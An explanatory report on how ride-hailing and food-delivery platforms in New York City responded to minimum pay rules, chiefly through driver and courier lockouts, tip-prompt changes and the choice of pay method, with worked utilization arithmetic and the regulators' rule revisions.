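# How labor platforms change their apps to get around pay and worker-status rules

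## How ride-hailing and delivery apps pay workers, and what the rules control

Labor platforms are companies such as Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Glovo whose apps match customers with people who drive passengers or deliver meals and groceries. The platform sets or influences the price and assigns the tasks, mostly through software that it can change quickly and for one city at a time. Most of these companies treat their workers as independent contractors, whom minimum wage laws usually don't cover. New York City, Seattle and Minneapolis have passed minimum pay rules for these workers. In California, Spain and the United Kingdom, legislators, courts and companies have disagreed over whether the workers are employees. Companies have often responded to such rules by changing their apps.

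### One delivery, from log-in to payout

A delivery begins when a courier opens the app and marks herself as available. The platform controls this step. It approves new accounts, and it can cap the number of couriers in an area or make them book shifts. It can also stop approved couriers from logging in or staying logged in, which is called a lockout.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025), an economics paper on Seattle's delivery market, describes how most apps offer work to couriers. While a courier waits, the software looks for nearby tasks and shows her an offer with the pickup and drop-off points, the estimated time and distance, and the total pay. She can accept the offer, reject it or let it time out. Rejecting it typically brings her fewer and less desirable offers afterwards. The platform therefore controls both which offers she sees and how a refusal affects later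 ones.

Once a courier accepts an offer, she travels to the restaurant, waits for the food and takes it to the customer. How long this takes depends partly on her and partly on choices the platform made earlier. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which set the city's pay rate for couriers, lists changes platforms might make to get more deliveries out of each hour of trips. None of them requires changing the pay rate. Platforms could bundle several orders into one trip, send the offer closer to when the food is ready, or be stricter with couriers about lateness. On the customer's side, they could shorten the maximum delivery distance, put nearby restaurants higher in the search results, or vary fees and order minimums with the expected length of the trip.

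Pay has several parts. According to DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works*, a help page for its couriers, base pay runs from $2 to $10 or more per offer, depending on estimated time, distance and "desirability". Offers that couriers tend to avoid therefore pay more. Promotions add to base pay by rewarding work at busy hours, a set number of deliveries, or accepting several offers in a row. They can differ between couriers, for instance by how new someone is to the platform. The platform also sets the customer's fees, so it decides how much of any rise in labor costs to pass on to customers.

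The last part of pay is the tip, and the platform sets when the customer is prompted to leave one. On most apps, a tip left at checkout is included in the total on the offer screen, so the courier can consider it before accepting the job. A tip after delivery depends on the customer returning to the app. The timing matters because tips made up between 52 and 62 percent of base pay plus tips on the major delivery platforms in Washington State in late 2023, as An and colleagues found, compared with about 12 percent in ride-hailing. A law on base pay alone therefore covers less than half of what a courier earns from a typical delivery. Customers tend to tip in proportion to the price of the meal, which lets a platform offer attractive jobs at low base pay.

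After the drop-off, the courier is often on a residential street some way from the next restaurant. She can stay there or head back towards a busier area, at her own expense. Ride-hailing follows much the same sequence, with passengers instead of meals.

### Trip time, on-call time and utilization

Pay rules divide a courier's day into trip time and on-call time. Trip time runs from when she accepts an offer until she completes or cancels the delivery. For drivers, though, New York's ride-hailing rule counts only the time with a passenger in the car as trip time. On-call time is the rest of the time she is logged in and able to receive offers. The utilization rate is trip time divided by all logged-in time, for one platform or for a whole industry.

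Suppose a courier logs in for 60 minutes and makes two deliveries of 18 minutes each. She has 36 minutes of trip time and 24 minutes of on-call time, so her utilization rate is 36/60, or 60 percent. If each delivery pays $4 in base pay and $5 in tips, she makes $18 in the hour. Her base pay is $13.33 per hour of trip time but only $8 per hour logged in, and much of the argument over pay rules is about which figure should count. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found the same average split between trip time and on-call time, with couriers on call for 24 of every 60 minutes they logged. But combined utilization at Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash fell from 68 percent in early 2021 to 52 percent in the spring of 2022, before any pay rule applied.

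Multi-apping, or logging in to more than one app at once, can lower the measured utilization rate. If the courier keeps a second app open during the same hour and gets no work from it, that platform records another 60 minutes of on-call time. The two platforms together then record 120 logged-in minutes and a utilization rate of 30 percent, although the courier was just as busy as before. The department found that in late 2021 couriers spent 17.7 percent of their recorded time logged in to more than one app, with an average of 2.02 apps open during that time. Real hours were therefore about 85 percent of recorded hours (1/(0.823 + 2.02 × 0.177)).

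### Pay floors

A pay floor is a legal minimum for pay on platform work, which legislators can set per task, per unit of trip time or per logged-in hour. The choice determines who bears the cost of waiting time. The table applies three invented floors to the courier above, in an hour with two deliveries and in an hour with one.

| Pay floor | Two deliveries (60% utilization) | One delivery (30% utilization) |
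|---|---|---|
| $5 per delivery | $10 | $5 |
| $33.33 per hour of trip time | $20 | $10 |
| $20 per logged-in hour | $20 | $20 |

A city that wants couriers to average $20 an hour, but lets platforms pay only for time on trips, can set the trip rate at $33.33 an hour to cover a normal amount of waiting. That rate is $20 divided by 0.60, which assumes a utilization of 60 percent, meaning couriers spend 60 percent of their working time on trips. If utilization falls below that, couriers average less than $20 an hour.

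Each type of pay floor also gives the platform a different reason to change its settings. Under a per-task floor, the platform saves money by bundling more orders together, if the law counts a bundle as one task. Under a floor on trip time, it gains from shorter trips, and idle couriers cost it nothing. Under an hourly floor, an idle courier costs as much as a busy one, so the obvious way to save money is to let fewer people log in.

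Platforms generally prefer to count less waiting time. Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash asked New York City to exclude the time couriers spent waiting before an offer they rejected or let expire. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refused, reasoning that considering offers is part of the job. Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, argues the workers' side in *Making Gig Work Pay*. He estimates that unpaid time makes up as much as 40 percent of effective working time, which is consistent with the city's figure.

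### Tests of worker status

Cities need special pay floors because ordinary minimum wage law does not cover all workers. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act sets the federal minimum wage and overtime pay for employees but not for independent contractors. The Act does not define independent contractors, as Reed Smith explains in *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* (2026), so courts and the Labor Department have had to work out a test. Other countries classify workers differently. British law, for example, has an intermediate category with a right to the minimum wage but fewer protections than employees have.

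The other way to regulate platform pay is to change workers' employment status, either by rewriting the test for who is an employee or by presuming that workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise.

A worker's status generally depends on who controls the work. A court may consider who sets the price and the hours, whether the worker can refuse a job without penalty, whether she can work for competitors, and whether she can win her own customers. Courts in some countries give great weight to whether she may send someone else to do the job. A contract term that allows this, called a substitution clause, is evidence against employment because employees normally have to do the work themselves.

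U.S. federal policy on worker status has gone back and forth. The 2024 test (eCFR, the online code of federal regulations) has six factors, none of them necessarily decisive. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a replacement that takes effect on January 22, 2027. The new test gives the most weight to two factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss, and puts actual practice above what a contract would allow in theory. State and local laws still apply, so a courier can be a contractor under federal law and be entitled to a city's minimum pay rate.

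In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. Subasinghe explains that the treaty still guarantees the minimum wage only to platform workers in an employment relationship, and asks governments to consider extending it to the others.

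The convention and the new American rule both determine worker status by facts rather than contractual labels, but which facts matter is disputed. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that algorithmic task allocation, pricing, ratings, monitoring and the power to deactivate an account can all be evidence of control, even with no human supervisor. A law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, he thinks the convention leaves room for countries to presume that workers are employees. Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026), in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App-Based Contractor Work*, stress that workers influence their earnings by choosing when and where to work and which offers to take. The Labor Department reasoned similarly in a 2019 opinion letter. According to Fisher Phillips' *Department of Labor Says Certain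 Gig Workers Are Contractors*, the department treated free choice of hours and the right to work for other apps as signs that the company had little control.

Platforms and workers can describe the same app differently. A courier's right to turn down any job suggests independence, but it gives her less independence if every refusal moves her down the queue for the next good offer. A court would have to know how the software treats refusals to judge how much less.

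Pay floors and status tests also give platforms conflicting incentives over the same app settings. A platform that must pay couriers for on-call time has a reason to schedule them and discourage refusals, but both count as evidence of control in status tests. A platform that wants to keep its couriers as contractors therefore has a reason to let them log in and refuse work as they please, which tends to produce more unpaid waiting.

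### Violation, adaptation and market adjustment

Couriers' pay or hours can change after a new rule for three different reasons. One is that the platform may have broken the rule, by paying less than the required minimum or by leaving out trip minutes that the law counts. The remedy in that case is enforcement.

The company may instead have made an adaptation, meaning a change in response to the rule that arguably keeps it within the rule's letter. For example, it might limit log-ins after a city starts requiring pay for on-call time, if the law does not forbid it. A company may present such a change as compliance, but a court may later find that it was a violation all along.

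Market adjustment is the unplanned change that results when many people respond to new prices. Suppose three couriers share six deliveries an hour at $9 each, tips included, so each courier makes $18 an hour. A new law raises the pay to $12 a delivery, and a fourth courier starts work because the job now looks better. If customers order as much as before, each courier makes one and a half deliveries an hour and again earns $18, while utilization falls from 60 to 45 percent. This happens under what economists call free entry, which means that anyone eligible can start at any time, so higher pay draws in more workers. The same adjustment can happen without a new law. An and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle of markets where Uber itself raised the rate per trip. More drivers joined, they waited longer between trips, and hourly earnings returned to their earlier level.

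In practice, market adjustment and adaptation can be hard to tell apart. Tips may fall because customers facing a higher bill give less, which is market adjustment, or because the platform moved the tip prompt, which is adaptation. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection expected that either could happen. The best evidence of adaptation is a setting that changes in the regulated city around the date of the rule but stays the same elsewhere. Free entry also depends on a setting. If a platform kept the fourth courier out, the other three would make $24 an hour and she would make nothing.

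AI safety researchers use the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the permitted option that is closest to a forbidden one and still serves the same goal. Labor platforms are a good place to look for this behavior because their aim of keeping labor costs down is fairly plain and outsiders can often see their settings. But a platform under a new rule may not reliably move to the closest option still open. It can also absorb the cost, hire its workers as employees or leave the city, and none of these is obviously the smallest change from what it did before.

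## Uber and Lyft lock drivers out under New York City's ride-hailing pay formula

In February 2019 New York became the first American city with a pay floor for app-based drivers. The Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the agency that licenses the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, based the floor on the utilization rate. Uber and Lyft began locking drivers out within months, and did so again in 2024. In 2025 the TLC rewrote the rule to stop the lockouts.

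The pay floor grew out of a study that the TLC commissioned in 2018 from Michael Reich, a labor economist at UC Berkeley, and James Parrott, an economist at the New School in New York. Their report, *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers*, found that drivers' median earnings fell from $25.78 an hour in September 2016 to $22.90 in October 2017, and that 85 percent of drivers earned less than the equivalent of the $15 minimum wage. Four in five had acquired a car to enter the business, which made it expensive to quit when pay fell. The City Council then directed the TLC to set a minimum.

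### The 2019 formula

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2018) gives the minimum for an ordinary trip within the city:

minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilization rate

The formula counts miles and minutes only while a passenger is in the car. The mileage rate covers the cost of the car, fuel, insurance and maintenance. The minute rate is meant as take-home pay and is $17.22 an hour divided by 60. To get $17.22, the TLC started from the $15 minimum wage and added $1.32 for the payroll tax an employer would have paid and $0.90 for paid time off. Before the rule, 72 percent of trips paid less than that standard, according to *An Earnings Standard for New York City’s Independent Contractor App-dispatched FHV Drivers* (Parrott, 2019).

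Dividing by the utilization rate pays drivers for their time without a passenger. The TLC put utilization at 58 percent, so a driver who logged in for an hour would have a passenger for 34.8 minutes. At $0.287 a minute, she would make $9.99, and dividing by 0.58 raises that to $17.22. For the TLC's standard example, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the minimum pay was $23.00.

The formula also gave companies a reason to keep drivers busy. At 70 percent utilization, the minimum for the same trip drops to $19.06, but the driver still nets $17.22 an hour because she spends more of that hour carrying passengers. The TLC planned to give each company its own utilization rate after the first year, so a company whose drivers waited longer would have to pay more per trip than its rival.

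A company can raise utilization by filling more of its drivers' time with trips or by reducing the time that counts. Parrott and Reich expected companies to take on fewer new drivers, line up the next ride before the current one ended, and promote shared rides. They also thought companies might favor drivers who already worked very long hours when assigning trips. Their examples did not include shutting out drivers who had already joined.

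### The first lockouts

Both companies first stopped hiring drivers in New York, Uber on April 1, 2019 and Lyft on April 19, The Drive reported. Uber attributed its freeze to the TLC's rules. In June, Lyft began blocking drivers from logging in when demand was low, according to *Lyft Plays Hardball in New York City*, a post on The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers. Drivers who wanted to start work had to wait for demand to rise or drive to a busier neighborhood.

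Lyft exempted drivers who had completed at least 100 rides in the previous 30 days, and later raised the threshold to 160. Uber followed with restrictions that The Rideshare Guy considered harsher, including lockouts that lasted hours. Vice spoke to more than a dozen drivers and reported that a growing number were driving at least 60 hours a week to keep the apps from cutting their hours. The quotas took away much of drivers' freedom to choose their hours, which Uber and Lyft had long cited as evidence that drivers were independent contractors.

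The pay formula was probably not the only reason for the lockouts. The TLC was also telling the companies to reduce the time drivers spent cruising without a passenger. According to The Rideshare Guy, cruising made up about 40 percent of miles driven, and the companies had until the following February to bring it down to 36 percent. Lockouts would help with both rules, so the 2019 episode alone can't show how strongly the companies were responding to the pay floor.

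These lockouts continued until the pandemic began in the spring of 2020. By then, Lyft had sued over the formula and lost. The TLC stopped calculating new utilization rates when trips collapsed. The planned rates for individual companies never took effect, and the utilization rate stayed at 58 percent for all of them.

### The 53 percent threshold

The TLC returned to the question in 2022. Its first attempt, set out in its *Notice of Promulgation* (2022), kept the utilization rate in each company's pay formula at 58 percent unless the company's own yearly utilization fell below 52 percent or rose above 64 percent. The rule also split waiting time evenly between the two companies when a driver was logged into both apps. Uber sued, and in January 2023 a judge blocked the rule because the TLC had not sufficiently explained its pay increases.

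The TLC adopted a simpler version that March. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2023), one utilization rate would apply to the whole industry, and each January the agency would calculate the rate for the previous calendar year. The formula would keep using 58 percent unless the calculated rate was below 53 percent. In that case, the formula would use the calculated rate for one year starting March 1, and the pay floor would rise.

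The TLC lowered its proposed utilization threshold from 56 percent to 53 percent because companies and drivers had asked for a rule that gave less reason for lockouts. The gap between 58 and 53 percent would let utilization dip in a slow year without costing the companies anything.

But the gap also created a jump in pay at the threshold. *High-Volume Minimum Driver Pay Proposed Rules* (Glynn, 2025), a presentation by the TLC's director of policy research, gives $27.69 as the minimum pay for the standard trip before the 2025 increases. The table shows how that minimum would change with the industry's utilization in the previous year, ignoring inflation.

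| Utilization in the previous year | Rate in the formula | Minimum for the standard trip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | 58.0% | $27.69 | none |
| 53.0% | 58.0% | $27.69 | none |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $30.36 | +9.6% |
| 50.0% | 50.0% | $32.12 | +16.0% |

A fall in the utilization rate from 58 percent to 53 percent cost the companies nothing, but a fall to 52.9 percent would have raised the pay floor by 9.6 percent (0.58/0.529). The companies completed about 239 million trips in 2024, so paying drivers one extra dollar per trip would have cost them about $239 million a year.

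Suppose drivers log 1.9 million hours in a year and spend 1 million of them with passengers. Utilization is 52.6 percent, and the floor will rise by about 10 percent. If the companies remove 50,000 idle hours by closing their apps at quiet times, the total falls to 1.85 million hours and utilization rises to 54.1 percent. The floor then stays the same, even though passengers took just as many rides. Removing about 13,200 hours, or 0.7 percent of the total, would be enough to raise utilization to 53 percent.

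Drivers as a group receive the same pay for those trips in the current year, but the lockouts shift work from drivers who are shut out to those who stay logged in. The time that locked-out drivers spend trying to get back in does not count under the formula. All drivers lose the higher pay floor the following year.

The extra room for the companies also reduced drivers' pay. Whenever utilization was between 53 and 58 percent, drivers earned less per hour than the formula was supposed to provide. At 53 percent, they earned only 91 percent of that amount (0.53/0.58), because the formula assumed 58 percent.

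### The 2024 lockouts

From May 2023 through April 2024, the industry's utilization was 53.3 percent, just above the threshold. TLC chair Do (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* that utilization began to fall below 53 percent during 2024.

Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024) reported in June that Uber had begun locking drivers out the previous month. A longer version in the Press Herald quotes a full-time driver who was shut out four or five times a day. He used to make $300 to $350 in ten hours and now made barely $170. Uber said it closed the app to some drivers when demand in an area fell too far below supply. It also emailed its New York drivers to urge them to tell the TLC how its rules had hurt their earnings. On June 14, Lyft told its own drivers that it would soon have to lock them out too.

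The companies blamed the TLC and each other. The 2023 rule used an industry average, so idle time on Lyft could raise the pay that Uber owed. Uber's spokesperson complained that the rule "bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures". Uber's drivers were busier than Lyft's that year, but Uber was almost three times Lyft's size in the city, so it had far more influence on the average. Lyft argued that the regulation favored Uber.

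On July 31, 2024, the city announced a deal with Uber and Lyft to scale back the lockouts. City Limits reported that Uber would begin phasing out its restrictions, aiming to end them by early September, as long as Lyft kept its yearly utilization at 50 percent or more. Lyft would "minimize" lockouts, and both companies would stop adding drivers. In return, officials dropped a threat of new pay regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, called the deal a "corporate give-away".

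Uber's condition makes sense under an industry average. If Uber accounted for three quarters of logged-in time and Lyft was at 50 percent, Uber would need to reach 54 percent for the industry to average 53 percent. For each further point Lyft lost, Uber would have to gain another third of a point.

The deal worked slowly and only in part. Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that lockouts were continuing in early September. Uber had ended its lockouts by September 27, according to *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (Do, 2024). Lyft was still locking drivers out in mid-October, according to News 12 New York (2024), but it stopped later.

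### Bloomberg's investigation

The companies had described the lockouts as rare, and the public had no data to check this because only the company and the driver know when a lockout occurs. In *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Bloomberg reporter Leon Yin describes how his team collected its own evidence.

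The reporters built an automated WhatsApp line where drivers could send screenshots when an app locked them out. They tested it with a small group from the drivers' union, then advertised it online and with fliers in parking lots near Kennedy Airport. Over three weeks from mid-August 2024, nearly 900 drivers, or about 1 percent of those registered in the city, sent more than 7,300 screenshots. A team checked the company and time on each screenshot and discarded any it could not confirm. In addition, 119 drivers, some of whom may also have sent screenshots, offered to be interviewed.

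The team also recorded prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes to see whether lockouts happened near surge zones, areas where ride prices rise because passengers outnumber available drivers. It found that:

- lockouts occurred in practically every hour of every day;
- Uber locked out 81 drivers during hours when it had guaranteed them access, on 109 occasions;
- more than 430 lockouts took place near a surge zone, and in nearly half of those cases the surge price then went up.

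The first two findings are strong evidence that lockouts weren't rare or confined to a few quiet hours. The surge finding casts doubt on Uber's explanation that it restricted access when demand was low. But it doesn't show that lockouts raised prices, because prices may have been about as likely to rise without them. Participation was voluntary, and drivers with the worst experiences had the most reason to take part, so the screenshots can't show what share of all drivers or working hours the lockouts affected.

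Bloomberg recalculated drivers' pay for six months of past trips under different versions of the formula and concluded that each company had withheld millions of dollars. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024) cited hundreds of millions. Such estimates depend heavily on what utilization would have been without lockouts. They also measure what drivers would have received under a higher pay floor, which the companies owed only if utilization for the year ended below 53 percent.

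Neither company denied locking drivers out. An Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg, "We agree that lockouts are horrible," but said the rule left a choice between "restricting access at times of low demand, or kicking drivers off Uber altogether". Lyft said it used lockouts nowhere else, which is good evidence that the companies were responding to New York's rules and not just to a shortage of passengers. Food delivery apps in the city, which are under a separate pay rule, have also limited log-ins. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into whether Uber and Lyft had illegally coordinated to limit drivers' pay.

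### Did the formula force the lockouts?

Uber defended the lockouts most fully in comments on the next rule from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), published in the agency's *Proposed Rules* (2025). It argued that the method of calculating utilization had made it necessary to restrict drivers' access to the app, and that the TLC had known this would happen. According to Uber, TLC staff said at a meeting in October 2022 that platforms would probably limit access to keep utilization up. Uber added that Parrott and Reich had alluded to access restrictions in 2018 and had said higher utilization would benefit drivers because they would get more rides per hour.

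The TLC replied that companies should have limited the number of drivers they took on. At the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Meeting* (2024), Do called "onboarding only to lock them out on the back-end" a "frankly heartless way to manage drivers". The TLC quoted the same pages of the 2018 report that Uber had cited, which refer to "limiting the entry of new drivers into their systems". That phrase describes a waitlist better than a lockout. Shared rides, another method the report had suggested, had fallen by about 95 percent since the pay floor began.

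The TLC's reading of the 2018 report is better than Uber's. But by 2023 the TLC had good reason to expect lockouts, since it had seen them in 2019 and set the 53 percent threshold partly to discourage them. That supports Uber's claim that the TLC anticipated the lockouts, but it doesn't show that the TLC approved of them.

Uber also said that it had already done what the TLC wanted by keeping a waitlist since January 2024 and strictly limiting new activations. According to the June 2024 press story, Uber froze sign-ups even earlier, in April 2023. The TLC maintained that both companies had kept adding drivers for years. Neither side's argument included the number of drivers activated in those months, which is needed to settle the dispute. The July 2024 agreement to pause onboarding suggests that at least one company was still adding drivers.

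A hiring freeze would in any case have worked too slowly by May 2024, because drivers who had already joined could still log in for more hours. Lockouts were a much faster way to raise the yearly average in the eight months left. The formula made lockouts profitable, but Uber also had a third choice beyond the two it presented. It could have let utilization fall below 53 percent and paid the higher floor in 2025.

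Do accused the companies of gaming the system. But the 2023 rule had no clause on access to the app, and it defined utilization by the time drivers were logged in or on a trip, so time when the app had locked them out did not count. The lockouts were therefore a way of adapting to the rule without violating its text.

### The 2025 rule

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) adopted a new rule on June 25, 2025, and it took effect on August 1. The TLC's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the new pay formula gives companies less to gain when they lock drivers out, and that separate clauses restrict how companies can carry out lockouts.

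The formula now divides the minute rate by 53.3 percent and the mileage rate by 68.5 percent, the share of miles that drivers cover with a passenger. Both figures come from May 2023 through April 2024, the last twelve months without lockouts. The old 58 percent figure was based on limited data from before 2019, some of it from two companies that had since left the city.

Separating time from distance shifted pay from miles to minutes. The TLC raised the mileage rate for drivers' expenses by 7.7 percent, to $0.850, but the larger divisor more than offset the increase, so pay per mile fell from about $1.36 under the 2024 rates to $1.24. Pay per minute rose from about 58 cents to 66. Pay for the standard trip rose 5 percent, to $29.07. The increase is larger for slow trips through traffic than for fast highway trips, which may pay less than before.

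These utilization rates no longer change automatically. The TLC will monitor and publish the actual rates, but it can change the ones in the formula only through a new rulemaking, with public comment. This removes the jump at 53 percent, and locking drivers out this year no longer automatically keeps next year's pay down.

Uber objected that this let the TLC change the rates at any time, using data from any period it chose. Under the fixed rate, if utilization dropped to 50 percent, companies would owe no more per trip, and drivers' hourly pay for their time would be about 6 percent below the intended level until the TLC acted. The formula also gives each company less reason to keep its drivers busy, which was one of the original purposes of including utilization.

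The next clause requires a company to give a driver at least 72 hours' notice before restricting her access on a particular day. The TLC compared this to the city's scheduling rules for retail workers. Uber warned that a company might tell drivers to stay away and then have too few when demand rose unexpectedly.

Once a driver becomes available, the company must let her stay available for at least 16 hours. The period restarts after she has been off for eight consecutive hours. A driver who logs in at 6 a.m. must still have access at 9 p.m., even if she took the afternoon off. The TLC chose such a long period because many drivers work the morning and evening rush hours with a break between them. amNewYork described this minimum as a maximum, reporting that drivers could stay logged in for "up to 16 hours". The clause does not limit how long a lockout can last.

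Uber argued that drivers could abuse this by staying logged in for hours without intending to take a trip. The rule partly addresses that objection, because a company can still cut off a driver without notice for excessive cancellations or refusals, misconduct, a missing license, or violations of TLC rules or its own policies. Under the exception for company policies, a company could set a very high acceptance rate and exclude drivers at quiet times as a disciplinary measure, much as Lyft used ride quotas to decide who could log in freely in 2019.

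Finally, companies must now report when a driver's vehicle became unavailable, or when they prevented it from becoming available, and give the reason. The listed reasons are missing licenses, violations of TLC rules, violations of company rules, and "supply management". Since supply management is not one of the exceptions, a company that gives it as the reason for a mid-shift lockout would be recording evidence of its own violation. Each failure to give notice or allow access carries a $500 fine, so a single improper lockout of 1,000 drivers could cost $500,000.

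Under the rule, a company can still close its app to a driver for a whole day if it tells her three days ahead, and it can keep new applicants on a waitlist for as long as it wants. The TLC wrote that the notice requirements "do not mandate platform access".

### Since August 2025

Both companies had stopped their lockouts before the new rule took effect, so the main test of the rule is whether the lockouts return. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) describes lockouts in the past tense and mentions no fines under the access clauses. It also gives no utilization figures for drivers, so it is hard to tell whether the companies are avoiding lockouts because of the clauses or because they currently don't want to lock anyone out.

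Market conditions may have helped, since more trips in fewer cars would tend to keep drivers busier. Uber and Lyft trips were 4.9 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, while the number of licensed for-hire vehicles in good standing fell from 105,487 to 103,618. The TLC has also kept its cap on vehicle licenses, which limits how much additional drivers could add to idle time. The agency reported a modest uptick in drivers' median weekly earnings, which ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 before expenses. It raised the pay rates by another 3.36 percent for inflation in March 2026.

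Uber has meanwhile been passing more ride requests to taxis, including over 800,000 in Manhattan in one recent month. The TLC suggests that this lets Uber's own drivers stay in the outer boroughs. Taxis also pay a lower congestion toll, $0.75 per trip against $1.50 for ride-hail cars. Forwarding requests could also let Uber serve passengers without adding to the hours that count in the pay formula, though the TLC does not connect it to the pay rule.

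The access clauses could still face a challenge in court. In July 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against a separate city law that barred Uber and Lyft from deactivating drivers without just cause and advance notice. *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft In Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found the companies likely to prove that the law "substantially impairs" their contracts with drivers. The injunction does not cover the TLC's rule, but Uber made a similar argument in its 2025 comments, saying that the 72-hour notice requirement interfered with its existing contracts.

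## Food delivery apps restrict log-ins and move the tip prompt in New York City

On December 4, 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing minimum pay of $17.96 an hour before tips for food delivery couriers. That week, Uber Eats and DoorDash removed the tip option from their checkout screens. By early 2024, they were also limiting how many couriers could log in.

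The City Council had ordered the pay floor in 2021, and DCWP adopted it in June 2023 with a start date of July 12. Uber, DoorDash, Grubhub and Relay, a courier service for restaurants, challenged it in court. On July 7 a judge of the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court, suspended the rule while he considered the case. The companies lost, but the litigation delayed the floor by almost five months, and by two years for Relay. The rate rose to $19.56 in April 2024 and $21.44 in April 2025, and is now $22.13, according to DoorDash's *Guide to the New York City Earnings Standard*.

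### The two payment methods

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets platforms choose between two ways to meet the minimum pay requirement in each weekly pay period.

Under the Standard Method, a platform must pay each courier at least the minimum rate for her own trip time. It must also pay its couriers as a group at least the minimum rate for their combined trip time and on-call time. The platform decides how to divide the on-call pay among them.

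Suppose two couriers each log in for 40 hours in a week at the 2024 rate of $19.56. One spends 32 hours on trips and the other spends 16. The platform owes them $1,564.80 in total. It must pay the first courier $625.92 and the second $312.96 for their trips, but it can give the remaining $625.92 to either of them. If the busier courier gets it all, she makes $31.30 for each hour logged in and her colleague makes $7.82. Labor groups and elected officials objected that some couriers would get nothing for waiting, and asked for an hourly rate for each person. DCWP refused because it wanted platforms to have some flexibility.

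The Alternative Method covers only trip time. Its rate is the minimum rate divided by 60 percent, which was the average utilization of Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash from January 2021 to June 2022. At the 2024 minimum rate, that comes to $32.60 per hour of trip time.

Since April 1, 2024, a platform has generally had to keep its own utilization at 53 percent or more to use the Alternative Method. This requirement limits how long couriers wait unpaid. DCWP set the threshold by subtracting the typical weekly variation in utilization, seven percentage points, from 60 percent. The TLC uses the same threshold for ride-hailing, but DCWP derived its own separately. A platform may miss the threshold in two weeks a year and still use the Alternative Method. DoorDash had asked for a similar but looser exception.

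DCWP's first draft contained only what became the Standard Method. Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub, which did not pay for on-call time, asked for a method based on trips alone. Platforms and some couriers warned that paying for on-call time would lead companies to restrict log-ins and give couriers less freedom to refuse offers. DCWP added the Alternative Method partly to prevent this. It reasoned that a platform paying only for trips would save nothing on labor by raising utilization above 60 percent.

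The companies had proposed a much lower rate. Grubhub and DoorDash wanted to multiply the minimum rate by 1.156, and Uber Eats suggested a formula with nearly the same result. At the 2024 minimum rate, they would have paid about $22.61 per hour of trip time instead of $32.60.

### Why restricting log-ins saved money

Under the Standard Method, a platform pays the minimum rate divided by its utilization for each hour of trips, because it also pays for the time workers spend waiting between trips. The table compares the two methods at the 2024 rate of $19.56.

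| Utilization | Standard Method, cost per trip hour | Alternative Method, cost per trip hour |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | $44.45 | not normally available |
| 53% | $36.91 | $32.60 |
| 60% | $32.60 | $32.60 |
| 70% | $27.94 | $32.60 |
| 83% | $23.57 | $32.60 |

The Standard Method is cheaper for platforms than the Alternative Method when utilization is above 60 percent, and more expensive when it is below. At 83 percent, couriers wait about 12 minutes for every hour of trips, and the Standard Method saves the platform $9.03 on that hour. The platform then pays only about a dollar more for the hour than the $22.61 the companies had asked for.

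The easiest way for a platform to raise utilization is to let fewer couriers log in at quiet times. Figures in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption*, which extended the pay floor to grocery apps, imply that utilization across the restaurant apps was about 44 percent in the summer of 2023. A platform starting from that level would have had to cut its idle hours by about 30 percent to reach 53 percent and keep using the Alternative Method. Cutting them by about half would have brought it to 60 percent, and every further cut would have made the Standard Method cheaper.

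DCWP had expected Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub to use the Alternative Method and keep utilization near 60 percent. By the spring of 2025, utilization across the apps was about 80 percent. The Alternative Method removed the reward for going above 60 percent only while a platform used it, and any platform could switch.

DoorDash and Uber Eats both started on the Alternative Method. Fox 5 NY's *Uber Eats, DoorDash remove tipping during checkout for NYC customers* reported that each company promised $29.93 per hour of active time, the Alternative rate for 2023. DoorDash moved to the Standard Method on March 4, 2024, four weeks before the 53 percent threshold took effect. DoorDash's *Changes In New York City* said that the Alternative Method cost nearly twice the minimum wage for time on deliveries and was "simply unsustainable". Uber's courier page with the April 2024 rates also names the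 Standard Method as Uber's default. Relay already paid its couriers by the hour before the rule existed, which was close to the Standard Method.

### Reserved hours and courier tiers

In December 2023, Uber Eats began capping how many couriers could be online each hour, according to Documented's *500 Complaints and Counting* (2024). Couriers had to reserve their hours for the coming week. Those who had completed the most trips in the previous 28 days and accepted most of their offers chose first.

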